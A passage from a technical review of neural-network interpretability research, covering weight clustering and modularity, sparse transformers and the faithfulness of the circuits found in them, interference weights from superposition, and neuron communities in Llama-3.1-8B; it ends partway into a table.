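Filan and colleagues tested whether clusters appear just because training moves the weights. Networks trained on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, too many to memorise, learned nothing, and after pruning they were no more clusterable than their shuffles. With only 3,000 such images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and all ten were more clusterable than all of their shuffles, with 73% of a group's weight leaving the group, compared with 76% in the shuffles. Clustering therefore accompanies learning, but it doesn't show that a task has separable parts, because random labels on random noise contain no natural subtasks and these networks still clustered about as much as ordinary digit classifiers. Clune and colleagues found much the same in simulated evolution.

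Networks do seem to divide more when the task has separable parts, though. In another experiment, each image showed two digits side by side. In one version, the digits always belonged to the same class, so a network could classify the image from either half. In the other, the digits were unrelated, and the correct answer was the last digit of their sum. After pruning, the share of weight leaving a group was 6 percentage points below the shuffled level for unrelated digits and 1 point below it for matching ones. The difference was much smaller with images of clothing, at 3.4 points for unrelated items and 2.9 for matching ones.

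Filan and colleagues did not find a similar effect when they trained networks on a mixture of two kinds of image, digits and sets of vertical lines. The share of weight leaving a group was 74% for digits, 61% for lines and 66% for the mixture, so the mixture produced less clusterable networks than lines alone. They had expected the mixture to produce the most clusterable networks, on the assumption that different regions would handle different kinds of input.

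The interference estimate would predict this pattern. The network must process both halves of an image at once, so sharing neurons between them risks errors on every input. Digits and lines never appear together, so the network can use the same neurons for both without interference. However, the first result has a simpler explanation. A neuron that recognises the left digit has no use for pixels from the right half, and pruning removes useless weights whether or not they cause errors. The second result is also hard to generalise because some networks had low accuracy on the line images.

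### Do the groups do different jobs?

If the groups are useful units for analysis, they should function differently from arbitrary sets of neurons. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, compared a cluster's neurons in one layer with 19 random sets of the same size from that layer. They measured each set's importance, which is how much silencing it lowers the network's accuracy, and its coherence, which is how much its neurons respond to the same features of the input.

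Highly important groups were more common among the clusters than expected by chance, but the average cluster was not always more important than a random set. Clusters were also reliably more coherent than random sets, though only for features other than the class label. For example, the neurons in a cluster might all respond strongly to some texture without all responding strongly to images of dogs. Filan's thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, summarizes the work as showing that clustering finds important and coherent groups, but that not all the groups it finds are both. A low n-cut is therefore a reasonable way to choose which neurons to examine first, but it is weak evidence about any particular group.

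Hod and colleagues also clustered neurons by how strongly their activations correlate. This is closer to later work that uses activity to find groups in language models.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, objected to grouping neurons at all, because two computations can share a neuron while using entirely different weights. The neuron then does little more than pass signals along for both. They therefore searched for modules among the weights. After training a network, they froze its weights and trained a mask that keeps or deletes each one, aiming to preserve performance on one subtask with as few weights as possible. The remaining weights are the module for that subtask.

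They tested for two properties expected of a well-organised program: separate modules for different functions, and a single module for a function that occurs twice. To test the first, they trained a network to add or multiply two numbers, using the same inputs and outputs for both operations. The masks for addition and multiplication shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in between, which suggests some specialisation.

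For the second, a network had to compute a + b and c + d, using separate inputs and outputs for the two sums. The networks learned addition separately for each sum, although one set of weights could have served both. When Csordás and colleagues deleted all the weights that a feedforward network needed for the first sum, its accuracy on that sum fell to 20%, while its accuracy on the second stayed at 94%. The corresponding accuracies were 2% and 100% for a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps and so could have done one sum after the other.

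In this experiment, the feedforward network received only one pair of numbers at a time, with the other pair set to zero. It never had to compute both sums at once, so interference can't explain why it computed them in separate modules. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on what the network computes. Two separate modules may therefore contain the same algorithm, and an analyst who understands one doesn't automatically understand the other.

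*Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of modular weights with modular computation. It applies the n-cut and the shuffle test to each MLP block of DeiT-III, a transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs. On average, the original model's n-cut was 0.27 below that of its shuffles. The gap grew to 0.54 after pruning 70% of the weights and retraining, and to 1.03 after pruning 90%. By the usual measure, pruning made the weights much more modular.

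Zhang then looked for the smallest circuit behind each of 100 classes, testing each candidate by fixing all the nodes outside it at their average activations and checking how often the model still made the same decisions about the class. The circuits contained an average of 15.0% of the nodes in the original model and between 15.6% and 15.9% in the pruned models. Circuits for different classes overlapped at least as much after pruning as before. The pruned models' circuits contained far fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere.

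Pruned models are more fragile, which could inflate the measured size of their circuits. When Zhang fixed a random 10% of nodes at their averages, the original model kept 76% of its accuracy, while the models with 70% of their weights removed kept about half. With a gentler replacement, using activations from other images, one heavily pruned model no longer had clearly larger circuits than the original, but no variant of the test found clearly smaller circuits in the pruned models. This is strong evidence against treating modular weights as a sign of simpler decisions, at least when the modularity comes from pruning a finished network.

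### Training networks to be modular

Researchers can change training to strengthen the clusters, most easily by changing the starting weights. Filan and colleagues randomly assigned each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then strengthened the initial weights between neurons with the same tag and weakened the rest. They trained and pruned the network as usual. On digits, the share of weight leaving a group was 48%, compared with 74% for a normal start, and accuracy was nearly the same (98.3% and 98.4%). The method had much less effect on convolutional networks.

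This suggests that, for a task as easy as reading digits, accuracy hardly constrains how modular the weights are, so a network can stay close to the arrangement it started with. If interference put strong pressure on these networks, those with a normal start should have moved further toward the modular arrangement. The pressure may well be stronger in a language model, which has to fit far more computations into each layer.

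Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, modeled their method on the brain, where long connections take up space and energy. In brain-inspired modular training, each neuron has a position in space, and the training objective penalizes each weight by its size times the distance it spans. The algorithm also periodically swaps the positions of two neurons in a layer if this shortens the connections. The swap doesn't change what the network computes, but it helps gradient descent escape arrangements where some long connections remain.

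The resulting networks are sparse enough to read from a diagram. One network, trained to compute one formula using only inputs 1 and 3 and another using only inputs 2 and 4, split into two parts with no connections between them. Accuracy on digits fell slightly, from 98.5% to 98.0%. Prediction error on formulas rose by between about 30% and a factor of 11, but stayed small. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) applied a similar penalty to small networks that steer an agent around a grid. These networks developed separate modules for movement along each axis, but performed moderately worse.

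Visible modules don't always have separate functions. When Liu and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 59, it formed three parallel modules. Removing any one of them cut the accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. All three contribute to every answer, so an analyst has to study them together even though their weights are separate.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, tried to make modules directly. They assigned the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix to groups and measured the fraction of the sum of squared weights that lies inside the groups. In an ordinary network trained on photographs, spectral clustering into two groups gave 0.6, barely above the 0.5 expected from an arbitrary division. The excess may partly reflect the search for a good division, because they didn't compare it with shuffled weights.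 They report similar results for Pythia-70m, a small language model.

The clusterability loss, a term added to the training objective, rewards a higher fraction of weight within groups. The groups can be arbitrary blocks of neurons, because training moves the computation into whichever blocks are chosen. A small transformer learned modular addition perfectly with no weight between groups. For networks trained on photographs, the circuits for individual classes had 61% more parameters on average in the ordinary network than in the modular one. Connections between groups made up less than 0.4% of all parameters, so deleting them can't account for the difference, and the network must have reorganised its computation more widely.

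However, the groups did not become more specialised. In the photograph classifier, some groups were necessary and sufficient for recognising particular classes, such as trucks, but arbitrary groups in the ordinary network were about as specialised. In a version of the language model Gemma trained on chemistry questions, the groups hardly specialised by topic with or without the clusterability loss, and the modular version performed worse.

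The measure also understates small weights because it squares them. In the four-neuron layer with cross weights of 0.1, 9% of each group's weight leaves the group, but only 1% of the squared weight does. A network can therefore score almost perfectly while keeping many weak links between its groups, and these links can still cause interference.

### Language models with very few weights

In 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream. This leaves few connections for unrelated computations to share, though it doesn't require the network to form groups.

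To measure the benefit, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they set every activation outside it to its average value. When the models predicted text equally well, circuits in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary ones.

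The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe completely. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects the opening quotation mark and another distinguishes the two types, with a positive output for double marks and a negative output for single ones. A later attention layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. The circuit needs nine connections. Its main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so it isn't an isolated module, but it is feasible to trace them all.

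Understanding another circuit helped predict mistakes in the full model. The model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average, and the full model did make mistakes on long lists.

Sparse training uses computing power inefficiently, and it has not worked well beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes these drawbacks as "a terrible cost" for being certain that there are few interactions between parts.

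### Are the small circuits real?

Small circuits are useful only if the model actually uses them. Jacob Drori's post *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker result on the third. But the search for circuits could also find mechanisms that were not in the model. Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model should continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes.

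In a second test, the model read sentences about two people and chose the pronoun for the first. During the search for circuits, the two people always differed in gender, so a circuit could succeed either by tracking the first person or by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second method. Yet many of the 77 successful searches returned a circuit that was almost always wrong on such sentences. Some nodes also had a different meaning inside the circuit than in the full model.

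One cause is a step that rescales the activations inside a transformer. Removing most nodes makes the activations smaller, and the rescaling then amplifies whatever remains, so a few nodes can produce an effect that originally needed many. When Drori held the scale fixed, the circuits became much larger. Zhang's experiment on photographs limited this amplification because otherwise the pruned models would have appeared to have smaller circuits.

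Drori blames the search method, not sparse training itself. Drori's experiments also set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori thinks using averages may give more faithful circuits, though with around 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. In a reply to the post, a researcher who decomposes weights into components reports the same problem. The researcher recommends removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside a circuit instead of all of them at once, because a circuit that really performs the task should keep working whichever subset is removed.

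A model can also produce the same answer through different sets of neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested 16 prompts and found that a circuit of 20 neurons was usually enough to reproduce the model's prediction. For some prompts, though, removing the circuit left much of the prediction intact because other neurons supported the same word, so the circuit only partly explains the model's behaviour.

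### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search for circuits by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed across a large body of text. Another language model then wrote short rules for recognising those places, such as "inside a number" or "after a verb of speaking". To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A good rule had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance while covering no more than half of the text, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover at most 25%. The rule also had to work reliably on text that the rule-writing model had not seen.

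By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models had a reliable description, as did 9.6% in Drori's sparse model. The figure was 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's, and 0.4% in Pythia-70m. Since no one chose a task in advance, the result doesn't depend on the kind of search that Drori criticised. It supports the view that sparse training makes weights easier to understand, but most weights in the sparse models still have no reliable short description. Findings about single weights in a sparse model also should not be assumed to hold in a dense one.

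Forced modularity shows that a network can do certain tasks with nearly separate parts, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary networks do those tasks the same way. Gao and colleagues found that, for models of a given total size, keeping fewer nonzero weights made text prediction worse, so the additional weights in a denser model help it predict text. Zhang suggests that a network trained under a sparsity or modularity constraint can learn a computation that fits the constraint, whereas pruning only removes weights from a computation learned without it. This would explain why forced modularity has produced smaller circuits and pruning has not, but testing it would require training Zhang's transformer with sparse weights from the start.

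Gao and colleagues have begun to connect sparse models to dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" at every layer that translate each model's activations into the other's. They also run mixtures of the two models, in which a bridge switches the computation from one model to the other partway through, and train the sparse model so that the mixtures' predictions match the dense model's. An analyst could then find a circuit in the sparse model and use a bridge to translate a change in its activations into a change in the dense model's. The results are preliminary, and even if the two models give the same outputs, they may compute them differently between bridges.

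## Why do large weights remain between features that have nothing to do with each other?

Gao and colleagues obtained small circuits by forcing nearly all of a transformer's weights to zero. In an ordinary transformer, almost every part has some connection to almost every other, because they all read from and write to the residual stream. If one part writes along one direction of the stream and a later part reads along another, their connection strength is the dot product of the two directions. This dot product is a virtual weight, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021 as the product of one layer's output weights and a later layer's input weights.

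A virtual weight is zero only if the two directions are at right angles. A stream with 768 dimensions can have at most 768 directions at right angles to one another, and models need far more. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier MLP layers typically contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and the later ones contain as many again. Possible next tokens also outnumber the stream's dimensions. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, a language model that scores more than 128,000 possible next tokens from a stream of 4,096 dimensions.

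Most pairs of features therefore have a nonzero virtual weight, whether or not that weight is useful. Researchers call it an interference weight if it doesn't improve the model's predictions or makes them worse.

### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest example comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, where Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress a list of features x into fewer numbers and then recover it:

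x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W compresses the features, its transpose Wᵀ expands them again, and b holds the biases. Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i, so entry (i, j) of WᵀW is the dot product of directions i and j. WᵀW is the table of virtual weights between the features and the outputs. To copy the features perfectly, WᵀW would need ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

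With three features in two dimensions this is impossible, because WᵀW has rank at most 2 and the identity matrix has rank 3. If the features are rare and equally important, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with directions (1, 0), (−½, √3/2) and (−½, −√3/2). The virtual weights are then:

| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 1 | −½ | −½ |
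| To output 2 | −½ | 1 | −½ |
| To output 3 | −½ | −½ | 1 |

The weights of −½ serve no purpose, but they cause no errors when only one feature is present at a time. If only feature 1 is present, with value 1, the outputs receive 1, −½ and −½, and the ReLU turns these into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If features 1 and 2 are both present, each lowers the other's output by ½, and the outputs are ½, ½ and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 0.

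The triangle needs no bias because all its unwanted weights are negative. The earlier example of five evenly spaced features does need one, because the ReLU would otherwise let through the false readings of 0.31 between neighbours. The model can remove these readings by lengthening the directions until the diagonal weights are 1.45 and setting each bias to −0.45. A feature with value 1 then comes out as 1 and its neighbours as 0, but a feature with value 0.5 comes out as only 0.28.

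Crowding also sets a general lower limit on the size of the unwanted weights. When n features have directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the eigenvalues of WᵀW add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero. The squares of the matrix's entries therefore add up to at least n²/m, of which the diagonal accounts for only n. This means the root-mean-square size of the remaining weights is at least √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))), which is ½ for the triangle, 0.20 for 100 features in 20 dimensions, and about 0.015 for 128,000 features in 4,096 dimensions. Crowding in a wide stream thus makes some unwanted weights unavoidable but doesn't require them to be large.

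### Why are some of them large?

Large interference weights remain because removing them would barely reduce the loss. Suppose a landmark feature and a month feature never occur in the same text and have to share one dimension. The model can represent landmarks as 1 and months as −1. The virtual weight between them is then −1, as large in magnitude as the weight from each feature to its own output. This weight causes no errors. A landmark with value 3 contributes 3 to its own output and −3 to the month output, which the ReLU turns into 0.

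Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, found the same thing with more features. They used two sets of 100 features, and each input contained two features from one set and none from the other. The virtual weights between the sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. So two features can have a large weight between them because they never occur in the same input.

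As with circuits that share neurons, interference between directions in the residual stream depends on how much they overlap multiplied by how often they occur together. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) builds a measure from three factors, the overlap between two directions, how often both features are active at once, and how strongly they are active when they coincide.

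Needed connections can also create unwanted weights between other features. Suppose a model needs a connection of strength 1 from feature A to feature B. If another feature overlaps with A by 0.3, and a later feature overlaps with B by 0.4, those two features get a virtual weight of 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Every needed connection contributes weights in this way, and the observed virtual weight between any two features is the sum of these contributions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) derived this relation and called the effect weight superposition.

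The derivation assumes that the compressed weights are the sum of one contribution per connection, but Olah and colleagues now doubt that this always holds. Suppose a circuit has to double both the landmark feature and the month feature, which still share one dimension as 1 and −1. Adding the two contributions would give a weight of 4, but a single weight of 2 doubles both features correctly. The same doubt applies to the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, whose subcomponents also add up to the original weights. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), researchers have not yet tested whether such methods can separate useful connections from interference when the right answer is known.

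Some overlaps between features are useful, so a virtual weight that looks like leakage may be improving the model's output. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of toy model on real text, where each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage. Words that often appear together received similar directions, so the presence of "December" strengthened the output for "Christmas", usually correctly. This arrangement also needs smaller weights. Keeping all the features apart takes a total squared weight roughly equal to the number of features, but using the correlations can reduce that total to as little as the number of dimensions. Accordingly, related words formed clear clusters when the model had only 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay.

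### Interference without neurons

Interference weights are a linear effect, unlike nonlinear interactions at a neuron. A virtual weight gives the contribution of one source to one target, which does not depend on what else is present. In the triangle, feature 1 always adds −½ of its value to what output 2 receives. This does not change the output if feature 2 is absent, but lowers it by ½ if feature 2 is present with value 1. The usual formula gives a nonlinear interaction of −½.

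Here the interaction exists only because of the interference weight, but either can occur without the other. A neuron that computes a logical AND has a useful interaction but no interference weights. A transformer's direct path from the current token's embedding through the residual stream to the next-token scores is purely linear and contains no neurons, but it does have interference weights. Removing every interference weight would therefore still leave the useful interactions, which an analyst would have to measure separately.

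### Which weights are real?

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported the first signs of interference weights in a language model. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a longer list of rarely active features, to extract features from a one-layer transformer. Some of these features had sizeable weights to output tokens with no apparent connection to them. For a feature that responds to base64, a way of encoding data as text, these weights overlapped in size with the sensible ones, so discarding small weights would not have separated them.

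Olah and colleagues looked for the same pattern in toy models, where they knew which weights the task needed. Their main model copies 100 features through 20 dimensions, with each feature present 2% of the time. Of its 10,000 virtual weights, the 100 on the diagonal do the copying and the other 9,900 serve no purpose. The researchers consider two definitions of interference.

One definition of interference is the difference between the observed weights and the ideal ones, which the model would have if every feature had its own dimension. Another is based on removing one weight at a time and measuring the change in loss, the quantity that training minimises. A weight is real if removing it increases the loss, and interference otherwise. Suppose compression has shrunk a weight from an ideal 1 to 0.7. It contains −0.3 of interference by the first definition, but it is a real weight by the second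 because the model does worse without it. Both definitions take too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model.

Olah and colleagues also trained the toy model twice from different random starting points. The real weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in the two models were unrelated. After longer training, the real weights matched perfectly, and the interference weights became more regular but still differed between the models. This makes sense if the task determines the real weights and chance largely determines which unrelated features overlap.

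Agreement between models is not a reliable test in practice. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai et al., 2025) found that Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small share overlaps between seemingly unrelated features, and that these overlaps helped steer the outputs of much larger models.

In a harder toy model, the true circuit consists of eight unconnected blocks, and 128 features have to pass through 16 dimensions. Only about 200 of the 16,384 possible weights are real, but the interference weights overlapped strongly in size with the real ones. Most of the weights that should be zero lie between blocks, so a perfectly modular circuit can presumably produce observed weights that don't look modular. Olah and colleagues present all of this as preliminary, and they could not keep every property they wanted in the harder model when they trained it to convergence.

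### An interference weight in a trained transformer

Nicholas Turner, Jeffrey Wu and Joshua Batson looked for specific interference weights in a real transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). Their model has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. They replaced its 1,024 neurons with 4,096 more interpretable features from a transcoder, a network trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input using rarely active features. They then computed every virtual weight between tokens, positions in the text, features and output scores, including those that run through attention. This expanded the model from 2.9 million parameters to about 331 million weights.

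One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, which the model has to finish by predicting "E" after "IN". The largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the output scores raises the score of "utions" instead. But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only make predictions worse. The model still predicts "E" because the direct, attention and MLP paths all give it a fairly high score, whereas each path's top choice gets little support from the other two.

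Turner and colleagues measure two properties of a weight. Its effectiveness is how much removing it would change the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight w from the current token to the score of one possible next token, they estimate this as

effectiveness = ½ w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is 1 if the source token is present and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that the model gives to the target. If the source is present, a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of one half contributes 0.125. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 contributes only 0.00045. A large weight therefore has little effect if its target is never plausible when its source is present. The effectiveness of the weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective weights from "IN". If one sorts those weights by effectiveness,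 "T" comes first and "E" second, and both really do follow "IN".

Helpfulness is how much removing a weight raises the loss on average, so a negative value means the weight is harmful. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct token, measured in nats. Suppose a weight of 3 raises the probability of some token to 1 in 1,000. Removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.001 nats when that token is wrong and raises it by about 3 nats when it is right. The weight is therefore helpful on balance if its token is correct more than about once in 3,000 times. Because it takes so much text to tell whether a weak weight helps, Turner and colleagues measured helpfulness only for selected weights and for random samples, which they measured over a billion tokens.

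The size of a virtual weight was an unreliable guide to its role. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to pieces of Chinese characters, and these weights are helpful. But a feature for the ends of French and other European words has its largest weights to Arabic-script tokens, and these weights are ineffective and harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but some harmful weights remain mixed in with the helpful ones.

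Large weights can also cancel out. One feature responds mainly to line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. A second set of weights from positions, which runs through attention, contributes almost exactly the opposite amount, so together they do little more than add a constant. Attention provides similar input for line breaks and other whitespace in code, but strongly negative weights from the other whitespace tokens keep the feature off for everything except line breaks. An analyst who looked only at the largest positive weights would conclude that the feature tracks position.

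### Most connections barely matter, but many remain

Turner and colleagues removed the virtual weights, starting with the least effective. Removing 70% of them raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, which means the probability of the correct token fell by about 1% on average. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats and lowered that probability by about 7%. For comparison, the complete model is about 4.9 nats better than random guessing. Removing weights by size instead of effectiveness raised the loss far more.

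These results support the view that most connections in a network can be ignored. In every family of weights, the most effective helpful weights are also at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training should produce this pattern, because correcting a harmful weight lowers the loss a lot if the weight has a large effect and very little if it has a small one.

However, the 15% of weights that remain after the heavier pruning number about 50 million, 17 times the original model's parameter count. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the weights, roughly the original model's count, the model became much worse.

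Estimates based on helpfulness are not much more encouraging. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, though many of these averages were tiny, and about 40% had negative average helpfulness. The total helpfulness of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take only 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million. These figures assume that the effects of removing many weights add up, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

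Whether the tiny model is nearly sparse or still dense depends on how much of its performance an explanation has to account for. The last 9% of the helpfulness, from 90% to 99%, requires more than four times as many weights as the first 90%.

Turner and colleagues attribute the remaining large weights to their basis, the set of tokens and features between which they computed the weights. They suggest that the same model could look much sparser in a better basis. Suppose that 1,000 tokens can end a word and 1,000 others can start one. Describing how the first group leads to the second takes a million direct weights, all of which may be helpful. With one additional feature for "a word has just ended", it takes only 2,000. Removing interference more carefully would not reveal this simplification, because none of the million weights is interference.

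That explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet found the better basis for this model. The count of 331 million virtual weights also overstates how many can vary independently, because they are products of matrices with only 2.9 million parameters in total. Some of the transcoder's features also respond to several unrelated things, and the four attention heads probably do too, which would make the weights look denser. Since the model has only one layer, the result probably understates how crowded the stream becomes in a deep model.

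### Large weights as evidence of modules

A large virtual weight is weak evidence that two features belong to the same module. The landmark and month features had the largest possible weight because they never occurred together. A clustering method that ignores signs, as the normalised cut does, would treat this weight as a strong connection and might group the two features, although neither affects the other on real text. A small weight is equally weak evidence of independence, since its source may be active very often and its target may be a likely next token.

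The problem also occurs in larger models. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a feature in a deeper language model whose strongest weights from input tokens come from "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", but none of these tokens activates it. The feature also has a very strong weight from a feature in an earlier layer, and that connection does activate it.

Grouping features by effectiveness should work better than grouping them by weight, because effectiveness depends on whether the model uses a connection. The resulting modules would depend on the text used to measure effectiveness. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* points out that an attacker can design inputs that activate combinations of features that never occur in natural data. A connection that is harmless on ordinary text could matter a great deal on such an input, so modules found this way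 would not be guaranteed to be independent on every input.

Dense weights do not rule out a modular computation, since the eight separate blocks that Olah and colleagues studied also left large interference weights. To find out whether a language model has such blocks, it may be better to start with which parts the model uses together than with how strongly the weights connect them.

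## Do small groups of neurons in language models work as separate units?

Researchers can find out which neurons a model uses together by recording which ones matter most for its predictions on a very large number of prompts. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Igor Shilov and colleagues at Goodfire did this for Llama-3.1-8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons (32 layers of 14,336 each). They looked for neuron communities, small groups that recur across prompts, without deciding in advance what any group should do.

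### From prompts to communities

The search used ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues estimated how much every neuron contributed to the model's top prediction:

score = |h × ∂ log p / ∂h|

Here h is the neuron's output at the last token of the prompt, and p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. If a neuron outputs 2, and each extra unit would raise log p by 0.3, its score is 0.6. That is roughly how much log p would change if the neuron's output were set to zero. The estimate assumes that the effect is linear, which it isn't, but it takes little compute and seems good enough for choosing candidates. On four kinds of arithmetic prompt, the 40 highest-scoring neurons in one layer included between 61% and 93% of the neurons that an earlier study had linked to arithmetic with a more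 elaborate method.

For each prompt, Shilov and colleagues treat the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer as important, then count how often two neurons are important for the same prompt. Two neurons that are each important for many prompts will often coincide by chance, so they convert each count to a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the count expected by chance. Suppose two neurons are each important for 1% of the ten million prompts. By chance they would coincide on about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 31. If they coincide on 1,300, the z-score is about 9.6. Pairs become edges in a graph if their z-score is at least 8 and both neurons are important for at least five of the same prompts.

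The Leiden algorithm then divides this graph into communities. A community's score is the sum of the z-scores of all the edges inside it, minus a fixed penalty, γ, for every pair of members. Suppose three neurons have z-scores of 400, 300 and 20 with one another. When γ is 128, all three together score 720 − 384 = 336, more than the 272 for the strongest pair alone. When γ is 256, all three together score −48, while the strongest pair alone scores 144. A higher penalty therefore gives smaller communities. Since no single penalty suits every computation, the researchers used six values of γ between 32 and 1,024, pooled the results and kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

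### Testing the communities on new prompts

Neurons that are important for the same prompts don't necessarily work as a unit, so Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on another ten million prompts. They set chosen neurons to zero at the last token and measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's original predictions and the new ones. The divergence is 0 if the predictions don't change. If the model originally gave the next token a probability of 100%, a divergence of 0.2 means that this probability has fallen to about 82%, and a divergence of 0.7 means about 50%.

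A community passes on a prompt if it meets three conditions in the same set of layers:

- **Necessity:** silencing the community changes the predictions by at least 0.7.
- **Sufficiency:** silencing every other MLP neuron in those layers, apart from a few always-active ones, changes them by at most 0.2.
- **Layer necessity:** silencing the community as well, so that only the always-active neurons remain, changes them by at least 0.7.

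Testing whether a few neurons are sufficient is informative only on prompts where their layer is necessary. If the model could do without the whole layer on some prompt, any few neurons from that layer would count as sufficient.

On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community passed in at least one layer. On 8.7%, a single community passed in four or more layers at once, and on 3.3% it passed in twelve or more. With a limit of 16 neurons instead of 128, at least one community still passed in at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts. These figures apply to the contributions of particular layers, not the whole prediction, because when a community explains one layer, the other 31 MLP layers and all the attention layers are still working normally.

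A community can pass on any selection of its layers, and thousands of communities are tested on each set of prompts, so some will pass by luck. To estimate how many, Shilov and colleagues took the communities from a smaller run on one million prompts and shuffled neurons between them within each layer, so that each community kept its size and its layers. The shuffled communities covered 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones. This comparison is strict because every neuron in a shuffled community came from one that had passed. The difference of 7 percentage points therefore comes from which neurons are together. The remaining 3% may largely reflect neurons so influential that a community containing them passes whatever its other members are.

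### What the communities do

Most of the communities handle small, local decisions. Shilov and colleagues took one of the six clusterings and had another language model classify the 5,281 communities in it that passed on at least ten prompts. The model labeled 42% as completing common phrases, such as "each other", and another 20% as suppressing a particular word that would otherwise be too likely. Silencing one pair of neurons, for example, raised the probability of "fractions" after "we could conceivably give" from 21% to 74%.

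Grammar communities make up 2.9% of all communities but account for 15.3% of the prompts that communities cover. Retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic, copying from the context and recalling facts, accounts for 2.9% of the covered prompts, or less than 0.2% of all test prompts. Some of these cases are clear, though. For example, the model correctly continues "Prime factorization: 799 = 17 x" with 47, but it gives 43 a higher probability when a community of 42 neurons is silenced.

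The evidence for small units is much better for choosing between "is" and "are" than for factual lookup like the Eiffel Tower example. Shilov and colleagues suggest that models may dedicate a few neurons to frequent computations with exact answers because this reduces interference from other functions. That would fit the estimate that interference does the most harm to computations the model uses often. But they didn't test this explanation, and the method is also more likely to find frequent computations because those appear in more prompts.

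### Six neurons for the word after "an"

The word after "an" should start with a vowel sound. One community of six neurons, one in each of layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14, makes the model follow this rule. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential" with a probability of 75%. With the six neurons turned off, its top prediction is "crucial".

To check that the prompts weren't specially favourable, Shilov and colleagues sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed on them:

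| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
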